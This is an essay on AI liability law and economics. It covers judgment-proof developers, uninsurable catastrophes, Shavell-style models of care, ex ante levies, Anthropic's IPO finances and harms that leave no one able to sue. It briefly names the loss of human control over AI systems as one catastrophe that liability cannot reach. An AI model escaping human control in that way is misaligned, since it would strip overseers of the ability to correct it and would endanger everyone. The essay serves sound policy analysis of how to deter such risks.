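# Judgment-proof AI developers, uninsurable catastrophes and the case for ex ante levies

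## How liability is meant to make developers careful

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one causes to others. It is justified mainly because people who expect to pay for accidents try to prevent them. Compensating victims would not be enough to justify it, because ordinary insurance does this at much lower cost, as the economist Steven Shavell points out in *Liability for Accidents* (2008).

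Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) are subject to liability law like anybody else. But a company has less reason to expect to pay for harm when the possible harm exceeds everything it and its insurers own, and no reason when nobody would be left, or entitled, to sue. Some of the disasters that people fear from advanced AI, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of human control over AI systems, could meet both conditions. One proposed remedy is an ex ante levy, a compulsory charge on a risky activity that the developer pays in advance, whether or not harm follows. To judge such a proposal, one has to know how liability works and where it fails.

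### External harm and expected harm

The price of an AI system reflects its value to the buyer and its cost to the seller, but not the harm it may do to other people. Economists call this an external harm, or a negative externality. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor whose proposals have shaped much of the debate on AI liability, describes the main policy problem of advanced AI in these terms. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues that developers create risks, including catastrophic ones, that other people bear.

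How much is worth spending to prevent a harm depends on the expected harm, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a developer's new system carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of a $1 trillion loss. The expected harm is $1 billion. A $200 million safeguard that halves the risk would remove $500 million of expected harm, so society would gain $300 million if the developer bought it.

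Suppose for now that the developer could pay the whole trillion and would have to. Its expected bill then equals the expected harm, so it buys the safeguard, which costs 200 million dollars and saves it 500 million. It would refuse a further safeguard that cost 400 million dollars and halved the remaining risk, because that would save only 250 million, and society should refuse it for the same reason. In Shavell's notation, an injurer who spends *x* on care faces a total cost of *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, where *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident at that level of care and *h* is the harm. This is also the total cost to society. The injurer therefore keeps spending until the last dollar of care removes just one dollar of expected harm, and nobody has to tell it which safeguards to buy. J. P. Brown proved this result in 1973. Economists say that the injurer "internalises" the harm.

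The proof assumes that the injurer pays in full for the harm it causes and rationally weighs what it stands to lose. Three of Weil's opponents, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, doubt the second assumption. According to Weil, they worry that irrational developers may act carelessly however much they stand to lose.

### Negligence, strict liability and damages

Tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than broken contracts, has two basic rules for deciding who pays. Under negligence, the usual rule, an injurer pays only if it took less care than a court thinks it should have. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of a driver who runs someone over in a large SUV. The court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed so large a car or whether the trip was worth the danger to others.

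Because of that narrowness, negligence can produce the right amount of care but too much of the activity. Suppose the invented developer's system would earn 600 million dollars before any spending on safety, and courts regard the 200 million dollar safeguard as sufficient care. Under negligence, the developer buys the safeguard, owes nothing if disaster follows, and deploys the system for a gain of 400 million dollars. But even with the safeguard, the system imposes 500 million dollars of expected harm on strangers, so deployment leaves society 100 million dollars worse off in expectation.

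Shavell extends the point to any conduct that courts find hard to include in a standard of care, and gives research and development as an example. The gap is wide for AI. Weil argues that a developer that runs the customary tests before release will probably escape liability if someone then defeats its safeguards and uses the system for a huge scam, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

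Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. American courts reserve this rule mainly for "abnormally dangerous" activities, meaning uncommon ones that create large risks even when done carefully. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite pays for injuries from flying rubble, and the owner of a pet tiger pays for its bites. Weil wants courts to treat building frontier AI systems the same way. Strict liability would stop the hypothetical developer from deploying, because its expected liability would include the remaining 500 million dollars. Strict liability is also simpler for judges, who need to measure only the harm. Under negligence, they must also determine the best level of care and how much care the injurer took.

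A liable party pays damages. Compensatory damages aim to put victims back where they were, so a driver who wrecks a parked car owes its owner the price of an equivalent one. Lives have no market price. Shavell's survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005) explains that awards for a death tend to follow lost earnings, so they are low for children and the elderly. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil adds that tort awards leave out the value of life to the person who died. A developer whose AI could cause mass death would therefore underestimate the harm even if it expected to pay every award in full.

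Punitive damages are damages beyond the plaintiff's own loss. A factory might secretly dump waste in a river, where investigators can trace the source only one time in four. If each release does 1 million dollars of harm and the factory pays 1 million when caught, it expects to pay 250,000 dollars per release, so it will pollute too much. An award of 4 million dollars, of which 3 million is punitive, makes the expected payment equal to the harm. In Shavell's general formula, damages should equal the harm, *h*, divided by the probability that the injurer pays, *q*. Current American law generally requires a plaintiff to show malice or recklessness to win punitive damages, whereas the formula depends only on the harm and the chance of escape.

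### Charging after the harm or before it

Under liability, the injurer pays after the harm has happened (ex post), whereas a levy is charged beforehand (ex ante), whether or not any harm follows. Economists call such a levy a corrective or Pigouvian tax, after A. C. Pigou, who argued in the early twentieth century for taxing harmful activities.

Liability after an accident and a levy before it impose the same expected cost on an injurer that can pay either, if both are set accurately. The expected costs differ when the injurer has too little money to pay for the full harm. Shavell imagines a firm with 100,000 dollars whose pollution has a 1 percent chance of doing 1 million dollars of harm. After the accident the firm could pay only a tenth of the damage, but beforehand it could easily pay the expected harm of 10,000 dollars. This is the main attraction of a levy for catastrophic risks, where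 a firm may be able to pay for the expected harm but not for the harm itself.

A tax has that advantage but requires a harder estimate. A court measures the damage after an oil spill, while a tax authority has to predict it for each tanker, using details such as the strength of the hull and the fisheries and beaches along the route. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell, 2010) models a simpler tax based only on the amount of oil carried. In the model, owners ship less oil, but none of them trains the crew or hires a pilot boat, because they gain nothing by it. A charge makes its payers careful only if it is risk-priced, meaning that it falls when they make their own systems safer.

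A carbon tax is practical because a ton of carbon dioxide adds a fairly well-known amount to climate risk. Weil prefers liability for AI because nobody can work out in the same way how much one decision at an AI laboratory adds to the risk of catastrophe. This is a serious objection to a levy, but Weil accepts that every policy against AI risk depends on some estimate of the risk's size. Weil argues that juries would at least make their estimates later, after seeing how a particular system failed.

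### Shavell's four considerations

The choice between liability and control in advance long predates AI. Shavell (1983) reduced it to four considerations in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which a law journal published in 1984.

The first consideration is knowledge. If companies understand their risks and the cost of reducing them better than a public authority does, it is better to let them choose their own precautions under the threat of liability. Weil thinks this is true of AI companies, since they have most of the expertise. The second consideration is whether the injurer could pay for all the harm. The third is whether it might avoid being sued, because victims cannot trace the harm to its source or because each has lost too little to go to court. The last is administrative cost. Courts are needed only after someone has been harmed, whereas inspectors and tax collectors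 work all the time. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

For an ordinary software failure, all four factors may well favour liability, but for an AI catastrophe they conflict. Developers still know the most, but they could not pay for the harm and might never face a court, and the savings from waiting for an accident are small compared with a trillion-dollar loss. Shavell concluded in the 1980s that activities with large hazards to health or the environment ought to face direct constraints in advance. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), found that using both instruments is generally better than relying on either alone, because regulators know too little and injurers may escape payment under liability.

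A levy is one way to act before harm occurs and still use the developer's knowledge, because it sets a price and lets the developer choose how to reduce the risk. A safety rule prescribes the method. If a regulator orders the hypothetical developer to install the 200 million dollar safeguard, the developer complies and then pays nothing for the 500 million dollars of expected harm that remains. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) finds this fault in safety rules, which can secure care but leave injurers too ready to engage in the activity.

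Under a levy equal to expected harm, the developer would owe 1 billion dollars without the safeguard and 500 million with it. It would buy the safeguard, or use a cheaper alternative if its engineers could achieve the same reduction for 120 million. It would still owe the 500 million, so it would have to decide whether the system was worth deploying at that price. The regulator would need to estimate the risk with and without the safeguard, but would not need to know what safeguards cost.

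### Where the worry about insolvent injurers came from

Economists and lawyers studied injurers that cannot pay long before anyone applied the problem to AI. J. S. Summers gave it an early formal analysis in a law review comment, *Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983). In 1986, Shavell published a fuller model that included liability insurance and gave the judgment-proof problem its lasting name. Lawyers had sometimes reserved "judgment-proof" for people with no assets, but Shavell used it for anyone who cannot pay an award in full, so even a very rich company is judgment-proof against a large enough disaster. One of the paper's examples is an electric utility worth $100 million that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose only what it owns.

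Later writers used the two names interchangeably for defendants who could not pay and defendants whom nobody caught. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan proposed separating the two problems. The distinction matters for AI because a developer may have plenty of money and still not be sued.

The idea reached AI policy in the 2020s. In 2023 the economist Robin Hanson proposed extra damages for AI accidents that resemble the beginning of a catastrophe. In 2024 Weil proposed a related measure, punitive damages for near misses, which are harms small enough to compensate but caused in a way that shows a catastrophe could have followed. The same year Cristian Trout proposed that governments insure developers against the largest losses and charge them fees based on their risk.

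### The order of decisions

Anyone deciding on a levy should first consider the developer's ability to pay, meaning the most it could pay after a disaster from its assets and insurance combined. A hypothetical developer that could raise 100 billion dollars would cover only a tenth of a trillion-dollar loss. The second consideration is whether anyone could sue. Human extinction would leave no plaintiff, and a lesser disaster might still shut down the courts or leave victims without a legal claim. If a developer could pay for a harm and would certainly be sued for it, strict liability is enough for that harm without a levy.

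If it fails either test, other instruments may still close the gap. Courts could award punitive damages after near misses. Legislators could make insurance a condition of deployment, or demand a bond, which is money or a guarantee that the developer provides before it starts and forfeits if a stated event occurs. A levy is needed only for the expected harm that none of these covers, since charging developers for harm they already expect to pay for would make them pay twice and could stop systems worth having.

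Shavell reached a similar split between liability and a tax in a formal model of injurers who sometimes escape suit. The best policy in the model holds injurers fully liable when they are sued and uses the tax to cover the expected harm for which they are not sued. If victims sue in three cases out of four, the tax is a quarter of the expected harm. The model leaves out insolvency, so it does not show the right split for a developer that is certain to be sued but unable to pay.

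## Checking whether a developer could pay

A developer that can hand over at most $100 billion loses the same amount in a $100 billion disaster as in a $1 trillion one. It therefore has no financial reason to spend more on preventing the larger disaster. Shavell's model of this problem can be used to calculate how much less care a developer takes when it can't pay for all the harm it might cause.

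### How much care an insolvent developer takes

The socially optimal spending on care by an injurer, *x*, minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*H*, where *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident and *H* is the harm. If the injurer can pay at most *W*, which is less than *H*, it loses *x* without an accident and *x* + *W* after one, however large the award. It therefore chooses *x* to minimise its average loss, *x* + *p*(*x*)*W*.

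Each extra dollar of care lowers the probability of an accident by less than the one before. Society should stop spending when another dollar lowers it by only 1/*H*. The injurer stops sooner, when another dollar lowers it by 1/*W*, which is larger than 1/*H* because *W* is smaller than *H*. Shavell proved that care rises with the injurer's assets and that an injurer with few enough assets takes no care.

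The hypothetical developer has a *W* of $100 billion. Halving its 1 in 1,000 risk of a $1 trillion loss would save society $500 million but save the developer only $50 million in expected payments, a tenth as much, so it does not buy the $200 million safeguard. It still has some reason to be careful, and would buy the same safeguard for $40 million. But it rejects equally effective safeguards that cost between $50 million and $500 million, although society would gain from them.

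Under strict liability, the developer buys the $200 million safeguard only if *W* reaches $400 billion, because halving a 1 in 1,000 risk of losing $400 billion is worth $200 million. Under negligence, $200 billion is enough. A developer that has taken due care owes nothing after a disaster, so the safeguard eliminates its entire 1 in 1,000 risk of losing *W*. Shavell found more generally that negligence secures proper care from injurers who are too poor for strict liability to work.

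That advantage depends on the court knowing that a careful developer would have installed the safeguard. If the court requires only the industry's customary tests, even a rich developer gains nothing from installing the safeguard.

If *W* were $400 billion, the developer would still deploy the system, although society would be better off without it. The developer would earn $600 million, pay $200 million for the safeguard and expect to pay another $200 million in damages, leaving an expected profit of $200 million. Strict liability discourages deployment only when *W* reaches $800 billion, and a negligence rule doesn't discourage it at any value of *W*.

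| Ability to pay | Safeguard's value to the developer under strict liability | Safeguard's value to the developer under negligence | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $50 million | $100 million | It deploys without the safeguard under either rule |
| $200 billion | $100 million | $200 million | Negligence begins to secure the safeguard |
| $400 billion | $200 million | $400 million | Strict liability begins to secure it too |
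| $800 billion | $400 million | $800 million | Strict liability also begins to discourage deployment |

Ability to pay includes insurance, so a developer could raise its *W* by buying cover, but it has little reason to. A fair premium for $1 trillion of cover would be $1 billion, and $900 million of that would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. In Shavell's model, an injurer that cares only about average gains and losses buys no liability insurance, and one that dislikes risk buys it only if its assets are already large.

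### Safeguards that limit the damage

The safeguard considered so far makes the disaster less likely. Other safeguards reduce the damage without changing the probability. *Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) uses the example of a ship, where better navigation equipment prevents wrecks and lifeboats save people after a wreck. For an AI developer, safeguards that reduce the damage might include an emergency shutdown or a limit on how many copies of a new system can run at once.

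Suppose a shutdown mechanism would cut the $1 trillion loss to $500 billion. It would reduce expected harm by $500 million, as much as the first safeguard. But the developer would lose its $100 billion either way, so it would not pay anything for the mechanism, even though liability gives it a tenth of the proper incentive to prevent the disaster.

The incentive returns if the mechanism reduces the loss to an amount the developer can pay. Suppose it would limit the loss to $50 billion and cost $30 million. The developer expects to pay $100 million without it and $80 million with it ($50 million in damages plus the $30 million cost), so it buys the mechanism. If the mechanism cost $60 million, the total would be $110 million, and the developer would rather risk bankruptcy, even though the mechanism would remove $950 million of expected harm.

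Dari Mattiacci and de Geest proved that an injurer who can affect only the size of the harm takes either the right amount of care or none. It takes the right amount if *W* is at least *h*(*x*\*) + *x*\*/*p*, where *x*\* is the best level of care and *h*(*x*\*) the harm that remains. This threshold is $80 billion for the $30 million mechanism and $110 billion for the $60 million one. The second term grows as disasters become rarer, because the developer has to buy the mechanism for certain but would go bankrupt without it only once in a thousand cases.

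### Insolvent injurers who take too much care

Some insolvent injurers spend more on prevention than they should. The developer that refused the $60 million shutdown mechanism might, for example, buy a $40 million safeguard that halves the probability of disaster. It stands to lose $100 billion, so halving the risk is worth $50 million to it. Society would prefer that it bought only the shutdown mechanism. A disaster would then do only $50 billion of damage, and halving the risk would be worth just $25 million, less than the safeguard costs. The developer spends too much on preventing a disaster because it has not limited the damage one would do. Its choice costs society $540 million in expectation, against $110 million for the shutdown mechanism alone. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest found that this can happen when *W* is in a middle range.

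In *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (1990), the economist T. Randolph Beard had found another reason an injurer might take excessive care. Shavell assumed that spending on care does not reduce the money available to victims. If it does, an injurer who goes bankrupt would have lost that money anyway, so the victims in effect bear part of the cost of care, and the injurer may spend too much on it. MacMinn's *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (2002) showed that under the same condition strict liability can produce more care than negligence, the reverse of Shavell's ranking.

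Neither result changes much for rare catastrophes, because the discount equals the probability of disaster. A firm with a one in three chance of ruin would get a third off its safety spending. The hypothetical developer, whose risk with the safeguard is 1 in 2,000, would get $100,000 off the safeguard's $200 million cost. Under strict liability, the *W* at which it buys the safeguard falls from $400 billion to $399.8 billion, while under negligence it stays at $200 billion.

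### What Anthropic could pay

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published detailed accounts in the autumn of 2026 because it was about to sell shares to the public. These accounts allow a rough estimate of *W* for a leading developer.

Before its share sale in November, Anthropic had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) puts the figure at $131 billion, out of $141 billion that the company had ever raised. The sale brought in another $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). A little of that went to existing shareholders, who planned to sell about 3 percent of the shares on offer (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Anthropic therefore had about $200 billion in cash and short-term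 investments after the sale.

Profits add little to this. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The company blamed mainly the high price of computing power rented at short notice, along with $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Most of its net loss of about $80 billion in the first half of the year was a non-cash loss on notes that convert into shares, which became more valuable as the company did. Tully calculates that, without such non-cash items, Anthropic made an operating profit of $1.62 billion in those six months. Noteholders who become shareholders also stop competing with victims for the company's money.

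Anthropic's suppliers are a larger worry. By early November it had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Tully examined $630 billion of these contracts and found that Anthropic could not cancel $441 billion (70 percent) of them. If a disaster bankrupted the company, its suppliers would claim alongside the victims. If suppliers claimed the full $441 billion, victims claimed $1 trillion, and $200 billion were divided in proportion to the claims, the victims would collect about $139 billion. The suppliers' claims could be smaller, since they could rent much of the computing power to somebody else. But the cash will shrink as Anthropic pays its bills, and any lender with security over its assets would be paid before the victims.

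Victims could therefore have collected an estimated $140 billion to $200 billion in late 2026, not counting insurance or the sale of the business. Only at the top of that range would a negligence rule lead the developer to adopt the $200 million safeguard. Strict liability would require twice as much, $400 billion.

Insurance would not cover the shortfall. Anthropic told investors that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. It added that a single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might not have enough capacity for a catastrophe, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Its insurance had already failed to cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, as Sellers (2026) noted in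 *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Lawyers list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so Anthropic's warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. The warning about insurance is stronger evidence, because Anthropic knows what cover it has.

Anthropic's $200 billion in ready money would cover the damage from Hurricane Katrina, which was about $125 billion. It would cover only a little over 1 percent of the coronavirus pandemic's cost to the United States, which one estimate puts at $16 trillion. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, uses the Katrina and pandemic figures to argue that no AI company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

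### Whether a trillion-dollar valuation solves the problem

Investors paid $83 a share for Anthropic in November, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). A company worth that much seems able to pay for a $1 trillion disaster.

Victims could not count on Anthropic's valuation to cover their losses, because it reflects the profits that investors expect, and a catastrophe would destroy many of those profits. Customers would leave, and governments might order the company to switch its models off. To pay $1 trillion, Anthropic would have to add $800 billion to its $200 billion in cash by selling itself or issuing new shares. The business apart from its cash was worth about $1.3 trillion at the offer price, so it would have to keep more than 60 percent of that value after causing the catastrophe.

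But the objection has real force, because a fall in the share price also hurts the shareholders. If a disaster wiped out a $1.5 trillion company, its owners would lose $1.5 trillion, whether or not the victims received any of it. A 1 in 1,000 risk of that loss costs them $1.5 billion in expectation. Halving the risk would save them $750 million, so they would pay $200 million for the safeguard. Shavell's model uses *W* for both what the injurer loses and what the victims collect, because the two are equal. For a highly valued company they differ, and its care depends on what the owners stand to lose. On this reckoning, Anthropic at its offer price has enough at stake to take proper care against a $1 trillion loss that would ruin it. The hypothetical developer, with $100 billion at stake, is either less valuable or has found a way to shield its owners from the loss.

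High valuations help much less against larger losses. Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose their shares but owe nothing more. If a disaster cost $16 trillion, the owners of a $1.5 trillion company would stand to lose about nine cents for every dollar of harm.

A high valuation also makes some kinds of caution more expensive. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic warns investors that it may delay or restrict a model for further testing, which could weaken its competitive position. Suppose a delay moved a thousandth of the company's value to its rivals. The owners would lose $1.5 billion, twice what they would gain from halving the risk. Society would lose much less, because the rivals would gain most of what the company lost. Friedman describes the result as a race in which each company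 has reason to cut corners even if all of them would rather slow down. If a developer is losing the race, its valuation also falls, so it has less to lose just when a gamble looks most attractive.

### Keeping the risk in a subsidiary

Limited liability also protects parent companies, which generally lose only what they have put into a subsidiary. If the hypothetical developer ran its riskiest system through a subsidiary with $5 billion, the safeguard would save the subsidiary just $2.5 million in expected damages. But a court may hold the parent liable if it misused the arrangement or ran the dangerous operation itself, and customers may blame the parent whatever a court decides. For laboratories inside large groups, such as Google DeepMind within Alphabet, how much of the group's wealth victims could reach likewise depends on whether a court would hold the parent liable.

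Parent companies seem to respond to this protection. The evidence comes from Pat Akey and Ian Appel's study of industrial pollution, *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021). American law makes the owners and operators of contaminated sites pay for cleaning them up. Federal appeals courts used to disagree about when a parent had to pay for a subsidiary's site, and some held the parent liable because it controlled the subsidiary. In 1998, the Supreme Court rejected that approach in *United States v. Bestfoods* and held that a parent was liable only if it had operated the site itself or abused the corporate form.

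The ruling gave new protection to parent companies in some parts of the country and changed little in others. Akey and Appel compared toxic emissions from subsidiaries' plants in the two groups of regions before and after the ruling, so that nationwide trends would cancel out. Emissions in the newly protected group rose by 5 to 9 percent relative to the other. The plants did not seem to be producing more, and Akey and Appel attribute the rise mainly to lower investment in pollution control, which the judgment-proof model predicts.

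The rise was modest, perhaps because the subsidiaries themselves remained liable and regulators still watched them. Only the direction of the effect carries over to AI, not the 5 to 9 percent figure, because factories release chemicals every year and their owners can estimate clean-up costs, whereas no AI company has yet faced a bill for a catastrophe. Judson Boomhower's research on oil and gas producers in Texas, which belongs with the discussion of bonds, found an effect in the same direction.

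### Making other developers pay the rest

The industry as a whole might be able to pay when one developer cannot. Friedman proposes that when a company causes a catastrophe it cannot fully pay for, the other leading AI companies should cover the remainder. Each would pay in proportion to its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. The proposal is based on American guaranty funds, through which insurers pay the claims of a failed competitor.

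Under this rule the hypothetical developer would still save only $50 million by buying the safeguard. Its rivals would save up to $450 million, because they would owe the remaining $900 billion if a catastrophe occurred. They would gain by contributing the missing $150 million or by pressing the developer to act. Friedman relies on this incentive, and suggests that companies might share safety tools, agree on safety practices and submit to third-party audits.

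But rivals can press for a safeguard only if they know about it, and AI companies closely guard the details of their systems. The companies would also need to have the $900 billion. Nine more developers with $100 billion each would have just enough, but a catastrophe caused by one AI system would probably reduce the value of all of them at once. Friedman's formula also would not lower a company's share of the bill for buying an excellent safeguard, because the safeguard would not reduce its computing power, model size or revenue. To reward safety, the formula would have to include a measure of it.

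Friedman also considers making the guilty company spend everything it has before the others pay anything, which would keep its incentives as strong as under ordinary liability. Friedman hesitates because a company might fail just before making an important safety discovery, or its staff and technology might pass to someone less careful. But letting it survive would weaken its reason to take care, unless it had to repay the others later.

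### Whether fear of dying is enough

Some of the people who build AI expect that a catastrophe could kill them. Their lives are not among the company's assets, but dying would be a private loss that limited liability does not reduce. The risk of that loss might make them careful even if nobody could ever collect damages.

Fear for their own lives gives a developer's employees some reason to want safety, but a small one compared with the harm. Suppose the 1 in 1,000 disaster would kill everyone, including the developer's 5,000 employees, and that each of them values survival at $10 million, a little less than the figure American regulators use for a life saved. Their combined loss would be $50 billion, so halving the risk is worth $25 million to them. They would have to value their lives at $80 million each to justify the $200 million safeguard for that reason alone. Rich founders may well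 do so. But the employees are fewer than one in a million of those who would die, and fear for their own lives gives them no reason to count the rest. Employees who also care about other people will want more safety than this, but that depends on conscience, which varies from one company to another.

Fear restrains people even less when they think somebody else will build the system anyway. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent, and continues to develop it. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, said he had held back on AI and humanoid robots until he concluded they were coming regardless. "So you can either be a spectator or a participant," he said, in a remark that Friedman quotes. Someone who reasons like this may still spend money on safeguards for the company's own systems, but doesn't expect to be any safer by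 not building AI. And many disasters that would bankrupt a developer, such as an attack on another country's power grid, would leave its employees unharmed.

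## Checking whether anyone could sue

A developer loses nothing through liability if nobody can bring a claim, however rich it is. Weil sorts the harms that escape liability into two groups. Practically noncompensable harms are so large that nobody could enforce an award, because it would bankrupt the developer or because the disaster has left no working court. Legally noncompensable harms give the victims no claim, even if the developer could pay. Most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate, according to Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*.

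The chance of escaping a lawsuit compounds the problem of limited ability to pay. If victims manage to sue after a disaster with probability *q*, and the developer can pay at most *W*, the developer expects to lose *qW* per disaster. Under strict liability, the $200 million safeguard is worth buying only if *qW* is at least $400 billion. A developer that could pay the full $1 trillion would buy it if victims could sue after at least 40 percent of disasters. A developer with $400 billion would buy it only if a lawsuit were certain. Liability would give even the richest developer no reason to buy a safeguard that prevented only the disasters that leave no plaintiff.

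### Extinction and the collapse of the courts

Human extinction would leave no claimant, defendant or judge. Weil argues that joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the whole award from any one of several wrongdoers, does little good when "no one is alive to sue or be sued". This is a reply to people who hope such liability will solve the problem. An advance charge avoids the difficulty because the developer pays before the catastrophe.

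A lesser disaster could leave many survivors but no functioning legal system. The survivors would have valid claims, perhaps with good evidence, but no court to hear them. A short closure of the courts would matter little, since most claims could wait, and if the disaster struck only one country, foreign courts might stay open. An advance charge works here too, because the authorities collect it before the disaster.

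The charge still has to reflect how much risk the payer creates. If the danger is that a developer loses control of its own system, the regulator has to estimate how likely that system is to cause a disaster. This is hard, but the regulator at least knows which developer creates the risk.

### Small losses and distorted elections

Suppose an AI agent cheats 50 million people out of $20 each. The total loss is $1 billion, and every victim has a valid claim, but none has enough at stake to hire a lawyer. A class action solves this by combining their claims in one lawsuit. Some customers have given up the right to join one because their contracts require them to settle disputes individually in private arbitration. The Supreme Court upheld such a clause in 2011. Strangers who never accepted the developer's terms can still join a class.

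Election interference is a harder case because voters have no personal legal claim to compensation if AI-generated lies change the result, even though every citizen may be worse off. A candidate might sue for defamation but would struggle to prove that the lies decided the election. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, thinks a successful claim is unlikely. A class action would not help voters, because it only combines claims that people already have individually.

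A legislature could charge developers for this harm in advance even if no one could sue. But it would have to put a price on a distorted election and estimate how much each model raises the chance of one. In the United States, a charge that depended on the political content of a model's output would also invite a free-speech challenge.

### Long causal chains

A plaintiff has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. The connection must also be close enough for the law to recognise, a requirement called proximate cause. Weil illustrates the limit with Meta, which has released models that anyone can download and modify. If terrorists used a modified Meta model to build a bioweapon, a court could plausibly hold Meta liable. But suppose Chinese laboratories learned from the model and began to catch up, and OpenAI responded by rushing out a dangerous system.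 The victims could sue OpenAI and might even collect in full, but they could not sue Meta, which would pay nothing for making the race more dangerous.

Claims against Meta face both a legal bar and a lack of proof, and a levy removes only the legal bar. Suppose the release raised OpenAI's risk of causing a $1 trillion loss from 10 in 10,000 to 12 in 10,000. The added expected harm would be $200 million, and a legislature could charge Meta that amount. But a regulator has no good way to measure such a small increase when it depends on the decisions of several other companies. The release might also reduce the risk, if outside researchers used the model to find flaws. Weil suggests regulating open releases directly.

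A levy works better than liability when people know roughly how much a model adds to a risk but can't tell whether it caused a particular disaster. Courts generally require the plaintiff to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose terrorists have a 2 in 10,000 chance of starting a pandemic without an AI model and a 3 in 10,000 chance with it. If a pandemic follows, the probability that the model caused it is one in three. Without better evidence, such as records of the terrorists' conversations with the model, the developer pays nothing. If the model had raised the risk to 5 in 10,000, the probability would be three in five, and the developer would owe damages for the whole pandemic. A levy could instead charge for the added risk. If a pandemic would cause $1 trillion in losses, the levy would be $100 million for a model that adds 1 in 10,000 to the risk and $300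 million for one that adds 3 in 10,000.

Courts have occasionally divided damages in a similar way. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court considered claims by women with cancer whose mothers had taken DES, a drug for preventing miscarriage. Many companies had made it to the same formula, and the women could not tell whose pills their mothers had taken. The court let them recover from each manufacturer in proportion to its share of the market. Market share would work less well for AI, because a popular model may be much safer than an obscure one. To divide the damages properly, a court would need the same estimates of risk as a tax authority.

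Weil prefers liability to a levy partly because most AI harms should be easier to trace after they happen than to predict. This is a good reason when a developer's own system does the damage, but not when the harm comes from a race between developers, because each developer's contribution is hard to identify both before and after the harm.

### People not yet born

A disaster might damage the climate, the food supply or political institutions for generations. Some victims would be born decades later, and by the time they could sue, the developer and the evidence might no longer exist.

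Time limits are a smaller obstacle than they seem. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill on liability for AI products, would give claimants four years from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. The period could be longer for minors, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* summary. But courts may refuse such claims for other reasons. In 1991, New York's highest court rejected a suit on behalf of a girl whose grandmother had taken DES, partly to keep liability manageable.

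People who are never born because humanity dies out have no claim under any legal system. A levy does not require them to sue, but the authority that sets it must decide whether to count their losses.

### Governments and foreign developers

When a government's own AI causes harm, the law often bars the suit even when there is a claimant and ample proof. The United States allows many negligence claims against the federal government, but not claims over policy judgments or combat. Weil doubts that removing this immunity would change much, because officials respond more to political pressure than to the prospect of paying damages. A levy has the same weakness, since a government that taxed its own AI laboratory would only move money between its accounts.

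The Supreme Court decided in 1988 that military contractors can escape liability for a faulty design if they followed reasonably precise specifications that the government had approved. The government can still charge a levy to a private company that builds systems for it. If the government nationalised the leading laboratories, however, neither a levy nor liability would do much to make them careful.

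People harmed by a foreign developer's AI may win in their own courts but find that the developer has no assets there to seize. Weil proposes treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments, but doubts that the United States and China would agree to one. A country could collect a levy from any foreign developer that wanted to sell there, but not from one that did no business there.

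### How far the legal repairs reach

American states can sue to protect the general welfare of their residents when individuals can't or won't sue. In 1998, 46 states settled with the largest tobacco companies for about $206 billion, paid over 25 years, after suing over the cost of treating sick smokers.

States have begun to sue AI companies too. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it had misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety, particularly for children. Neely (2026) observes in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* that the suits are based on what the company said about its product, not on an argument that the model is dangerous. A developer that made no claims about safety could therefore avoid this kind of suit.

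A legislature could go further and authorise the state to sue over election interference or harm to later generations. That would supply the missing claimant, but the state would still need a working court and proof of what caused the harm. To prevent extinction, it would have to ask a judge beforehand to stop the dangerous activity. The judge would have to decide, without a disaster to examine, whether the danger was serious enough.

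Damages can make a developer careful no matter who receives them, so courts could order the developer to pay the state for harm to people who are unborn or impossible to identify. Georgia already takes 75 percent of punitive damages in product liability cases. But somebody must bring the case, and a plaintiff who keeps only a quarter of the punitive damages has less reason to sue.

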